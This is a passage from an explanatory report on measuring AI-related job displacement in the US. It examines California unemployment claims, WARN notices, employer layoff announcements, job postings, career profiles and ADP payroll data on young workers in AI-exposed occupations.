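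Through May 2026, they found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations. Claims in the three groups moved roughly in parallel before the pandemic and after ChatGPT's release. High-exposure occupations accounted for 30.3% of initial claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8% in 2017–19, but the increase was not statistically significant. In a month with 160,000 claims, a shift of 2.5 percentage points is about 4,000 claims. A shift of that size could occur without any extra risk to exposed workers if those occupations employed a larger share of Californians than before.

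Claims followed a different pattern in some parts of the workforce. Among people with a bachelor's degree, high-exposure claims rose from roughly 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from graduates in low-exposure jobs rose less. In the San Francisco Bay Area, high-exposure claims increased by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed high relative to the rest of the state.

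High-exposure claims also rose across California in two industries with many technology workers, professional services and information. UCLA CCPR's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* notes that claims have since returned to their earlier level in the information sector but remain high in professional services.

Hyman and colleagues call these rises an early, descriptive signal and do not attribute them to AI alone. They are right to be cautious, especially about 2023. The peak came eight months after ChatGPT's release, when technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic, and the average exposure of Bay Area claims had begun rising months before the release. Claims also tend to peak in summer, which exaggerates the rise from November to July. Pandemic overhiring is a weaker explanation for claims that remained high in 2025 and 2026,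 although high interest rates or a slowdown in technology hiring could still account for some of them.

The tracker shows no larger rise among young claimants than among older ones. This is weak evidence against the fall in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records, because few people under 25 apply for benefits and employers can cut entry-level hiring without laying anyone off.

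### Testing the tracker on known layoffs

A finding of no surge in claims is useful only if AI layoffs would show up in them. To check this, Hyman and colleagues picked six large employers that had publicly announced AI-driven mass layoffs taking place between March 2024 and April 2025. They took each layoff's planned date from the employer's official notice and counted claims from its former staff in the weeks around that date.

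Before the layoffs, the six employers together accounted for about 100 claims a week. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for several weeks, and a disproportionate share came from workers in highly exposed occupations. After allowing for normal staff turnover, the researchers estimate that roughly 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks.

The 58% is well above the 37% of job losers in the Bureau's survey, even though its denominator includes people who found new work quickly. The Bureau's figure is lower partly because it includes people who had only just lost their jobs. Staff at large companies are also more likely to have the steady earnings that benefits require. Munis quotes Alexander Hertel-Fernandez of Columbia University, whose research found that better-educated and better-paid workers are much more likely to apply. The Bureau's table shows that graduates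 are less likely to apply, so their take-up remains uncertain.

The test shows that the tracker can detect a sudden layoff at a big company. The researchers relied on company statements and press coverage to attribute the layoffs to AI, so the test does not establish that AI caused them. It also does not show that the tracker would detect many small cuts spread over several years.

Even fairly large job losses could be hard to see in the statewide total. Suppose 10,000 Californians in high-exposure occupations lost their jobs in one month and 58% of them filed a claim. The tracker's three-month average would rise by at most about 1,900 claims a month, or 4%. In the September update, the same average fell by 4.4% before seasonal adjustment, and the researchers considered the month unremarkable.

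The updates since June have shown no surge either. For October, the latest month available, California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) put the seasonally adjusted average at about 49,800 high-exposure claims a month, down 1.3% from September. With the Claude-based scores, the average was 64,500, down 2.0%. Every monthly change from July to October was within the range of recent fluctuations. The November figures are due on 17 December.

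Severance pay may also be holding claims down. Economists quoted in Allwork.Space's *U.S. Jobless Claims Remain Below Stress Levels Despite AI Layoffs* (May 2026) suggested that generous packages for technology workers might help explain why AI-related cuts had not raised claims nationally. If so, some of these workers may file when their severance runs out, and others will have found jobs by then.

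### Advance layoff notices

Hyman and colleagues used notices filed under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. The Act requires employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice of a layoff affecting 50 or more people at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). Notices can therefore reveal a large layoff before anyone claims benefits. But a company that dismisses 20 people at each of five offices may not have to file one, and a ten-person copywriting agency never has to.

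New York has stricter rules. Employers with 50 or more full-time staff must give 90 days' notice if they plan to lay off at least 25, according to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*. In March 2025 New York became the first state to ask about AI, by adding a checkbox to the notice form, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Employers must state whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses and, if it did, name the technology.

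A little over a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices but none had ticked the box, according to the National Law Review. HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) notes that the filers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which have all talked publicly about adopting AI.

Automation probably played a part in at least some of these layoffs, but the form gives employers wide discretion to conclude that it did not. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) noted in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* that the state had not definitively defined "artificial intelligence". A company that reorganises a department after buying new software can truthfully give restructuring as the cause. A bill introduced in January 2026, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would write the disclosure requirement into the state's layoff-notice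 law.

### What employers announce in public

Companies mention AI far more often in their public announcements. Since 2023, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, has counted the job cuts that US employers attribute to AI. The monthly figures vary widely. They reached a record 38,579 in May 2026, about 40% of all announced cuts, and fell to 1,265 in October, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

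In November the AI count rose back to 20,992, or 28% of the total. That brought the count to 142,393 for the year so far and 214,218 since 2023, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

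These are counts of plans, some of which take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). A company with that much time may be able to make some of the reduction by not replacing people who leave.

Goldman Sachs economists, who keep a similar tally, counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers made 1.8 million layoffs and discharges in June 2026, so layoffs attributed to AI are about 0.3% of a normal month's total. Goldman's count and Challenger's are close, but both depend on what companies choose to announce, so one does not independently confirm the other.

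Announced AI cuts can reach a record without visibly affecting benefit claims because the numbers are so small. In May 2026, the month of Challenger's record, initial claims fell to 0.121% of the labour force, or roughly 206,000 a week, the lowest share ever, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Unemployment Claims and the CLF*. If 58% of the 38,579 workers had lost their jobs at once and filed over the next ten weeks, they would have added about 2,200 claims a week, an increase of about 1%.

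### Why employers' reasons can mislead

The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) describes employers' motives for exaggerating AI's role in layoffs and for playing it down. A company that blames AI can look innovative, whereas one that admits to slow sales or excessive hiring looks badly run. Critics call this kind of exaggeration "AI-washing". A company may prefer to keep quiet about AI if it fears opposition from its staff or expects politicians to tax automation. Companies probably have more reason to cite AI when addressing investors, who reward talk of efficiency, than when filing a form with a state labour department.

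Some statements that attribute layoffs to AI are accurate but describe something other than displacement. Andy Challenger said in April that, whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, it is taking the money for those roles. A software company that dismisses 500 people to pay for data centres can fairly cite AI as the reason, even though no AI system does their former work.

Employers may also not know that AI is responsible. If a translation agency closes because its clients have started using a chatbot, the owner sees only falling orders and would probably blame weak demand. The Congressional Research Service gives a similar example from trade. Between 2004 and 2011, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked employers why they had made mass layoffs, and they attributed an average of 11,000 job losses a year to work moving abroad. Later research linked imports from China to the loss of about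 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year in the same period. The two figures measure different things, and the employers' figure is much lower because a factory can lose customers to Chinese competitors without moving any work abroad.

A low count in 2026 may not last. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman found companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns. In a recession, employers' stated reasons would be even harder to interpret, because weak sales and automation would both be plausible causes of the same layoff.

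None of these sources counts jobs that employers never offer. When an employer leaves a post empty after someone retires, it has no layoff to announce or notice to file, and the graduate it would have hired cannot claim benefits. In June, Goldman's economists used a model to estimate the wider effect and found that AI was reducing employment by a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. That is more than twice the rate of announced AI layoffs. Slower hiring could explain much of the difference, although the estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

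## Using job postings and online career profiles

An employer that stops hiring graduates may also stop advertising for them, so researchers look for the missing jobs in job postings.

A job posting records an employer's stated wish to hire but doesn't show whether anyone got the job. Online career profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, fill part of that gap because people list the jobs they took, usually with start and end dates.

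### From advertisements to an index

Suppose the copywriting agency advertises for a junior writer on its own website. A job board copies the advertisement, and another site copies it from the job board. A company that compiles a postings index has to recognise all three copies as one vacancy. If it misses duplicates and employers start using more job boards, the index rises even though there are no extra jobs.

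*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) reports that Lightcast, which sells job-posting data, gathers US postings from more than 220,000 websites and gives each an occupation and industry code. Lightcast labels a posting junior or senior only if the wording is clear, and puts the rest in an intermediate group. In a sample of 9.4 million postings, 7% were junior, 6% senior and 87% intermediate. Many intermediate jobs are probably open to beginners, so the junior label covers only some of the jobs graduates apply for.

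Finally, the company may weight the postings. Employers advertise office jobs online more often than building work, for example, so an unweighted index overrepresents office jobs.

The main alternatives to commercial data are the National Labor Exchange, which state workforce agencies run with an employers' association, and the government's Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). The table draws mainly on Beech's comparison.

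| | Commercial postings | National Labor Exchange | JOLTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data come from | Company sites, job boards and aggregators | Company sites and state job banks | A sample of about 16,000 workplaces |
| Frequency | Often daily | Daily | Monthly |
| Occupation | Yes | Yes, from the text of the posting | No, only industry |
| Counts people hired | No | No | Yes |
| Main weakness | Outsiders usually cannot check the methods | Misses jobs not posted online | Small sample |

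JOLTS can show whether a fall in openings came with a fall in hiring, but not whether it affected copywriters or nurses.

### Total postings and the entry-level share

The most useful statistics for finding hidden displacement are the total number of postings in occupations highly exposed to AI and the share of those postings that are entry-level. In this invented example, beginners lose 60 openings a month in two different ways.

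| Postings in highly exposed occupations | Total | Entry-level | Entry-level share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Employers switch to experienced staff | 1,000 | 240 | 24% |
| Employers cut all hiring by a fifth | 800 | 240 | 30% |

Researchers need both the total and the share, because the total does not measure the first kind of loss and the share does not measure the second. They also need the same figures for less exposed occupations, to see whether the change is specific to exposed work.

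Total postings have fallen sharply, but the size of the fall depends on the starting date. Lodefalk (2026) describes a widely shared chart showing that US job openings fell more than 30% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while share prices rose more than 70%. But in the Lightcast data, postings had already peaked in the second quarter of 2022. Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026) reports that New York's entry-level postings fell 37% between 2022 and 2024, but this comparison also starts from a year when hiring was unusually strong.

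Comparing entry-level postings with others is more informative. Revelio Labs (2025) found that entry-level openings in graduate occupations were over 35% below their January 2023 level, while openings for more experienced workers had begun to recover slightly. University of Minnesota Duluth's *You've got your degree–now what?* reports that highly exposed occupations' share of entry-level postings fell from nearly 60% in 2020 to 44.7% in March 2026. Only 7.6 points of that fall, about half, came after ChatGPT's release.

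Other research does not find that beginners fared worse than senior workers. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet in which junior and senior postings in highly exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel after spring 2022. Different definitions of an entry-level job may explain some of the disagreement.

### The Burning Glass and RAISE US report

The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US in November 2026. RAISE US is a nonprofit that works on retraining and whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.

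Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. An average share of 25%, for example, would have dropped to between 23% and 24.3%. The share barely changed across the wider economy, which makes a general hiring slowdown a less likely explanation. But the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when employers short of staff may have been unusually willing to hire beginners.

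The report also estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend (about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million). The table shows the shortfall under other benchmarks. The slower and faster trends start at the end of 2019 and run for 6.75 years.

| Benchmark | Expected jobs (millions) | Shortfall (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2019 trend | 33.4 | 1.5 |
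| Same trend, growing 0.5 percentage points a year more slowly | 32.3 | 0.4 |
| Same trend, growing 0.5 points a year faster | 34.5 | 2.6 |
| No growth since April 2023 | 32.6 | 0.7 |
| Same growth as the rest of the economy since April 2023 | 33.8 | 1.9 |

The shortfall would disappear if trend growth were only about 0.7 points a year slower, which is plausible given the ageing population and low immigration. But a trend fitted only to the years after the 2008–09 recession would probably be steeper and give a larger shortfall.

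White-collar jobs have fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. This fall is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on a trend, but it is measured from soon after the pandemic hiring boom. The researchers acknowledge that the end of that boom and higher interest rates may explain part of the shortfall.

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI causes a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month, which also suggests that AI explains only part of the 1.5 million shortfall. Even if that rate had held since April 2023, the loss would be about 460,000 jobs, less than a third of the shortfall. The shortfall also doesn't mean that 1.5 million people are out of work.

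### Changes inside the advertisements

An employer can keep advertising a job but change what it involves. To measure this, Wang and colleagues used one language model to extract three to ten tasks from each of their 9.4 million postings from January 2021 to June 2025. A second model labelled each task E0, E1 or E2, the exposure categories from *GPTs are GPTs*. The average exposure of postings peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 in 2023 and then partly recovered.

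They then separated two reasons for the change. Employers may post fewer jobs of an exposed kind (reallocation), or they may remove exposed tasks from the jobs they still post (redesign). With w as each kind of job's share of postings and E as its exposure, the change in the average since the base period is:

Σ(w₁ − w₀)E₀ + Σw₀(E₁ − E₀) + Σ(w₁ − w₀)(E₁ − E₀)

The first term is reallocation, the second is redesign, and the third is the interaction between them. Suppose half of all postings are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for nurses, with an exposure of 0.2. Later, analysts make up 40% of postings and their exposure has fallen to 0.5. Average exposure drops from 0.40 to 0.32. Reallocation contributes −0.04, redesign −0.05 and the interaction +0.01.

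From the third quarter of 2023, reallocation accounted for 52% of the movement in the real data, redesign for 39.5% and the interaction for 8.5%. These percentages are based on the size of each component, regardless of its sign, so in the example they would be 40%, 50% and 10%. Among junior postings, reallocation accounted for 60% and redesign for 18%.

A count of postings would miss a substantial part of the adjustment. But Wang and colleagues have no comparison group of employers that did not use AI, so they cannot show that AI caused either change. The overall movement is also small, with average exposure falling from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards.

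Employers can also put entry-level jobs out of beginners' reach by redesigning them. *AI upends entry level job market demanding senior skills from day one* (Fortune, 2026) draws this conclusion from the accounting firm PwC's analysis of more than a billion job advertisements. Between 2019 and 2025, AI-exposed entry-level roles that asked for skills such as leadership and judgement grew by 35%, while comparable roles that had not changed in this way shrank by 10%. If employers keep the entry-level label but expect more experience, the entry-level share can hold steady while graduates find it harder to get a job.

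### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

Career profiles let researchers study the people firms employ as well as the jobs they advertise. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, combined job postings with LinkedIn profiles covering about 281,000 US firms and 65 million workers. They count a firm as an AI adopter if it has advertised for someone to bring generative AI into its work. Using a keyword search followed by a language-model check, they found 131,845 such postings from 10,433 firms. These firms are 3.7% of the sample but account for 16% of its employment.

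Junior employment followed similar paths at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm, which removes any shock that affected both groups equally, also gave a fall of about 9%. The decline was concentrated in the junior occupations most exposed to AI.

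Adopters lost junior posts mainly because they slowed hiring. They hired 4.0 fewer junior workers per quarter than if they had followed the trend at other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this a reduction of about 80%, but they divide it by the average for all firms, 5.06 junior hires a quarter. Adopters are much larger and averaged about 15, so the reduction was closer to a quarter of their junior hiring. Junior departures also fell, by 1.1 per quarter, so the lost posts did not come from increased dismissals.

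The timing raises doubt about whether AI adoption caused the fall. The main comparison counts firms as adopters if they advertised an AI integration job at any time up to March 2025, but the fall began in early 2023, when most of them had not yet done so. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut junior hiring because they expected automation, though their data cannot test this. They also measured employment relative to the date each firm first advertised an AI integration job, and found no significant difference in the two years before it and a fall of 8% in the two years after. This is better evidence of a link with adoption, but it fits less well with the idea that firms cut hiring in advance.

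The 9% figure compares two groups of firms, so it does not estimate national job losses. Some of the juniors that adopters did not hire may have found work elsewhere. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) mentions anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but notes that the available evidence does not yet track where affected workers go.

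Employers give a more positive account. The Strada Institute surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior hiring staff in spring 2026. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they had reduced it, according to Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Because these are shares of employers, they don't show whether the total number of entry-level hires rose or fell. If nine firms each hire two more graduates and a tenth hires 50 fewer, 90% of firms have increased hiring, but total graduate hiring has fallen by 32.

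### When postings and profiles mislead

Some employers advertise jobs they do not intend to fill, perhaps to collect applications for later. Beech cites a 2024 analysis that put these "ghost jobs" at 18% to 22% of online listings. If their share is constant, ghost jobs inflate the number of postings but do not distort the trend. If their share rises from 10% to 20% while total postings stay at 1,000, real openings fall from 900 to 800 but an index of postings shows no change. Genuine vacancies can also go unfilled, for example because the pay is too low or the employer asks for too much experience.

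AI could distort the figures by making advertisements easier to write, so employers might post more of them for the same number of jobs. Chatbot-written advertisements might also describe the same work differently, and Wang and colleagues' method could misclassify the new wording as job redesign. Comparing postings with the number of people hired would help detect the extra advertisements but not the misclassification.

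Some jobs never appear in postings because employers fill them through referrals, internal promotion or word of mouth. If employers use these methods more often, postings fall even when hiring does not. Graduates may still be hired less often, because they usually have fewer professional contacts.

People update their career profiles late, which can make both hiring and departures look too low in the most recent months. If a graduate starts work in January but adds the job in June, data collected in March will miss her. Someone who has been laid off may still list the old job as current. Hosseini and Lichtinger downloaded their data in May 2025 and again in April 2026 to pick up late changes. Waiting made their record more complete, but their results for early 2025 were not final until more than a year later.

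## Using payroll records

Researchers can see changes in employment quickly in payroll microdata, the records of individual workers' jobs and pay held by firms that process wages. An employer has to record a new hire by the first payday, while a graduate may take months to add a new job to her online profile. ADP, the largest such firm in the United States, processes wages for companies that employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its records to find that young people in AI-exposed occupations have fallen behind their peers in employment.

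### What the ADP sample contains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP records only from companies with payroll data for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a company joining ADP would not look like a burst of hiring. Within those companies, they kept only full-time employees under 70, which left between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They also used a smaller sample of companies present since January 2018 to cover more of the years before ChatGPT.

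ADP sorts more than 7,000 standard job titles into occupations. The researchers gave each occupation its GPT-4 β exposure score from *GPTs are GPTs* and divided the occupations into fifths by score. The most exposed fifth includes accountants, customer service representatives and software developers. The least exposed fifth includes cleaners, warehouse labourers and home health aides.

About 30% of the records have no job title. The researchers filled gaps with the same worker's previous title or, if there was none, the next one. They dropped the records that still had no title.

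Compared with the wider economy, the sample has too many manufacturers and wholesalers, too few shops, hotels and restaurants, and hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees. It also has a larger share of workers in highly exposed occupations than national surveys do.

### Rebuilding the 19% figure

The headline figure compares two groups of workers aged 22 to 25 between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026.

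| Occupations | Share of young workers, November 2022 | Change in employment | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57% | −11% | −6 points |
| Three less exposed fifths | 43% | +10% | +4 points |
| **All** | **100%** | **−2%** | **−2 points** |

Employment of young workers in the exposed group fell 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. If it had grown as fast as in the less exposed group, it would have risen 10%. Employment was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been at that growth rate (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This shortfall includes both the 11% fall and the growth that did not happen.

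The number of jobs involved is modest. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a very similar ADP sample had 4.6 million workers in November 2022, of whom 7.4%, or about 340,000, were aged 22 to 25. If 57% of them were in the exposed group, that group had about 194,000 young workers. It then lost about 21,000 jobs and missed out on another 19,000 or so. The combined shortfall of roughly 41,000 jobs is just under 1% of the sample's employment.

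As in Dominski and colleagues' data, the missing young workers may be working in other occupations. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs. Later, 100 who would have become junior analysts become care assistants instead. The exposed group now has 900 workers and the other group has 1,100, so the same calculation gives a shortfall of 18%, although total employment has not changed. The real figures are close to this example, since young people's total employment fell by only 2%. Much of the 19% could therefore be disguised unemployment or different career choices.

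Overall, however, young people fell somewhat behind. Every older age group in the sample grew, by as much as 11% among those aged 35 to 40.

### Why earlier versions said 13% and 16%

The first version of the study, from August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline using data to July. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised this to 16% in November 2025, using data to September. Both figures came from a regression that adjusts for changes affecting a whole company. The 19% is a simple comparison of growth rates, so it isn't directly comparable with them. The same simple comparison gives 15% for the July 2025 data, which means the shortfall grew from 15% to 19% in 11 months.

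The regression removes the effect of company-wide changes in employment, as an invented example shows. One company employs 80 young people in exposed jobs and 20 in other jobs, while a second employs 20 in exposed jobs and 80 in others. The first loses a big customer and cuts every kind of job by a fifth, while the second makes no changes. Across the two companies, exposed employment falls from 100 to 84 and other employment from 100 to 96, which leaves exposed employment 12.5% below other employment. But a comparison within each company shows no gap, because neither treated exposed jobs differently from the rest.

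The adjusted estimates are now smaller than the headline estimate. By June 2026, young people's employment within companies had fallen by about 7% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 11% in the next fifth, relative to the least exposed. Under the August 2025 version's stricter rules for selecting companies, the fall in the most exposed fifth is about 5%, which is less than half the original estimate and no longer statistically significant. The fall in the next fifth is about 12% and remains significant.

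These changes came partly from improvements in how the researchers match job titles to occupations and fill in missing ones. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that the adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to such choices. The simple comparison is easier to check, but an unrelated slump in one type of company can distort it more easily.

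The adjustment can also remove real effects of AI. If a copywriting agency loses its clients to chatbots and shrinks every department equally, the regression attributes the loss to the company rather than to AI. The true effect of AI on young workers could therefore be larger or smaller than the adjusted figures.

### Total employment and older workers

The study found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

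This evidence is weaker than it looks because the sample contains only companies that survived. Employment in the sample grew about twice as fast as national non-farm payrolls, which rose 3.1%. If AI puts a translation agency out of business, the sample excludes the agency and all its staff in every month, including the months before it closed. A fixed group of surviving companies is therefore poorly suited to measuring economy-wide job losses, though it can still show differences between younger and older staff at those companies.

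Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment grew by about 10% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. In the sample that goes back to 2018, employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth. For workers aged 35 to 40, the difference was close to zero.

The gap shrinks gradually with age. For workers aged 26 to 30, it was about 5 points in the 2018 sample (not statistically significant) and 7 points in the 2021 sample (statistically significant). This pattern could appear if a company stopped hiring beginners, but would be unlikely if it needed fewer staff of every age.

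### Locating the change in hiring

Payroll records show when each person joins and leaves a company, so researchers can tell whether employment fell because companies hired fewer people or because more workers left. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears on a company's payroll after being absent the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from it. They divide the 12-month total of each by the number of workers in the group at the start.

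For a narrow age group, it also matters that people age out of the group and can move into an occupation with a different level of exposure. The table uses invented numbers for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Workers at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hires | +450 | +380 |
| Separations | −300 | −270 |
| Turned 26 or changed exposure group (net) | −150 | −150 |
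| **Workers at the end** | **1,000** | **960** |

The hiring rate falls from 45% to 38% and the separation rate from 30% to 27%. Employment drops by 4%, even though fewer people leave their employers.

The ADP data follow this pattern. Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at every age, in both the most and least exposed occupations. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. Hiring rates in these two fifths diverged after 2022, while the rates at which people aged out of the young group or switched exposure levels hardly changed. Hosseini and Lichtinger reached a similar conclusion from online career profiles.

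Layoffs can rise while the separation rate falls, because the rate counts both layoffs and resignations. In the example, the 300 separations might have been 250 resignations and 50 layoffs. If jobs elsewhere became scarce, the next year's 270 could be 200 resignations and 70 layoffs. Layoffs would have risen by 40%. This could help reconcile the payroll results with the rise in benefit claims that Hyman and colleagues found among Californian graduates from exposed occupations.

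A general hiring slowdown unrelated to AI could also produce some of the gap. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people start them at 22 or later. Many people in less exposed jobs start at 18 and are already on a payroll when they turn 22. If every employer cut hiring by the same proportion, the number of young workers would fall faster in exposed jobs than in less exposed ones.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that they find a similar gap in occupations where few workers have degrees, and among workers aged 18 to 21. The age at which people start work therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, although the results for 18- to 21-year-olds come from a smaller and more volatile sample. They present their findings as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the fall. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, and exposed and less exposed jobs were already following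 different trends before ChatGPT.

### Why pay barely moved

The ADP data show little sign of the lower pay that might be expected if employers wanted fewer junior analysts. Inflation-adjusted base pay followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI, for both young and older workers.

Average pay can hide a change, however, if the mix of workers shifts. Suppose an occupation has 50 new recruits earning $50,000 and 50 second-year workers earning $60,000, an average of $55,000. If employers hire half as many recruits, the average rises to about $56,700 without anyone getting a raise.

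To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and new hires. Among those who stayed, base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small and not specific to young workers. Among young new hires, starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure.

Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commission, shares and tips. Bonuses and shares are a large part of earnings in some of the most exposed occupations, so employers could have cut total pay without changing the salaries in the data. Employers may also be slow to lower salaries, so any fall would come later. Finally, AI may take over routine tasks in some occupations, leaving better-paid work, and expert tasks in others, leaving lower-paid work, so that the two effects cancel out.

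A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found a much larger effect on earnings. Among new graduates from the college majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. The two results are compatible. If a marketing graduate takes a job in a shop, her low pay reduces average earnings among marketing graduates but not average pay in marketing jobs. Payroll data sorted by current occupation can therefore show stable pay in an occupation while people who would once have entered it earn less.

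### Comparing ADP with a national survey

In the ADP sample, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell in all four regions of the country, by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. It is much less certain that companies outside the sample saw the same pattern.

The monthly CPS is too small to settle this. It includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in any month, and estimates for such groups often change by 20% or more from month to month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used the American Community Survey (ACS), a larger Census Bureau survey, to compare growth in the most and least exposed fifths between 2022 and 2024.

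In the ADP data, young people's employment growth was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth. In the ACS it was 2.2 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher, so sampling error in the survey is unlikely to explain the difference between the two datasets. Limiting the ACS to full-time civilian employees, to match the ADP sample more closely, changes its gap only to 1.9 points. The table divides that matched group by sector.

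| Sector | ADP gap | ACS gap | ACS 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −0.231 | −0.213 | −0.353 to −0.072 |
| Manufacturing, construction and other goods | −0.037 | +0.057 | −0.023 to +0.136 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −0.109 | −0.049 | −0.142 to +0.043 |
| Education, health and public administration | −0.074 | +0.245 | +0.104 to +0.386 |
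| Leisure and other services | −0.080 | −0.015 | −0.141 to +0.111 |

The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where many of the most exposed jobs are. This makes it more likely that young people in these sectors have lost ground nationally, although the survey's interval is wide. These sectors employ 34% of young workers in the ADP sample but only 22% in the ACS.

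This difference in sector mix explains little of the overall disagreement. Weighting the five ADP gaps by ADP's own employment shares gives an average of about −0.126. Weighting them by the survey's shares gives −0.109, still far from the survey's result. The calculation is rough because exposed jobs are not spread evenly across sectors, but it suggests that most of the disagreement lies within sectors.

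The ACS and ADP data differ most in education, health and public administration, mainly for the least exposed jobs. Young people's employment in those jobs fell by 12% in the ACS but rose by 15% in the ADP data. In the sector's most exposed jobs, their employment grew in both sources, by 13% in the ACS and 7% in the ADP data.

A change in the ACS may be partly responsible. The Census Bureau revised the population estimates it uses to weight the 2024 responses. The revision most affected people who are not householders, such as those who live in their parents' homes. Non-householders are more common among young workers in the least exposed jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weights, employment in the sector's least exposed jobs rose by 5% instead of falling by 12%, and the overall ACS gap grew from −0.022 to −0.047. Unweighted counts are not a reliable measure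 of employment either, but the difference suggests that the published ACS figures may understate the gap.

Workers moving to companies outside the sample could explain more of the difference. Suppose 1,000 young people have exposed jobs, 600 at large, established companies like those in the ADP sample and 400 at small, new or public employers that the sample barely covers. The established companies cut their 600 young workers to 522, a fall of 13%. If 65 of the 78 missing workers find similar jobs with the other employers, the national total is 987, a fall of just over 1%. If none do, the total is 922, a fall of about 8%. A sample of established companies would show a 13% fall in both cases.

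There is no direct evidence of how many people have made such moves. Applications to start businesses have been well above their pre-pandemic level, so some young people could be finding jobs at new companies. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that start-ups built around AI tend to be small and to employ more senior staff.

The comparison also stops in 2024. By mid-2026 the ADP gap between the most and least exposed fifths had widened to about −0.205. The ADP results are good evidence that employment of young people in exposed jobs fell at established companies, and the ACS supports them for professional, information and financial services. But they don't show that the 19% shortfall holds across the whole American labour market.

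### The monthly dashboard

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) and ADP Research launched a public dashboard in June 2026 to update these results every month. It uses data from companies with five years of continuous ADP records, about 25,000 at launch, and covers more than 730 occupations.

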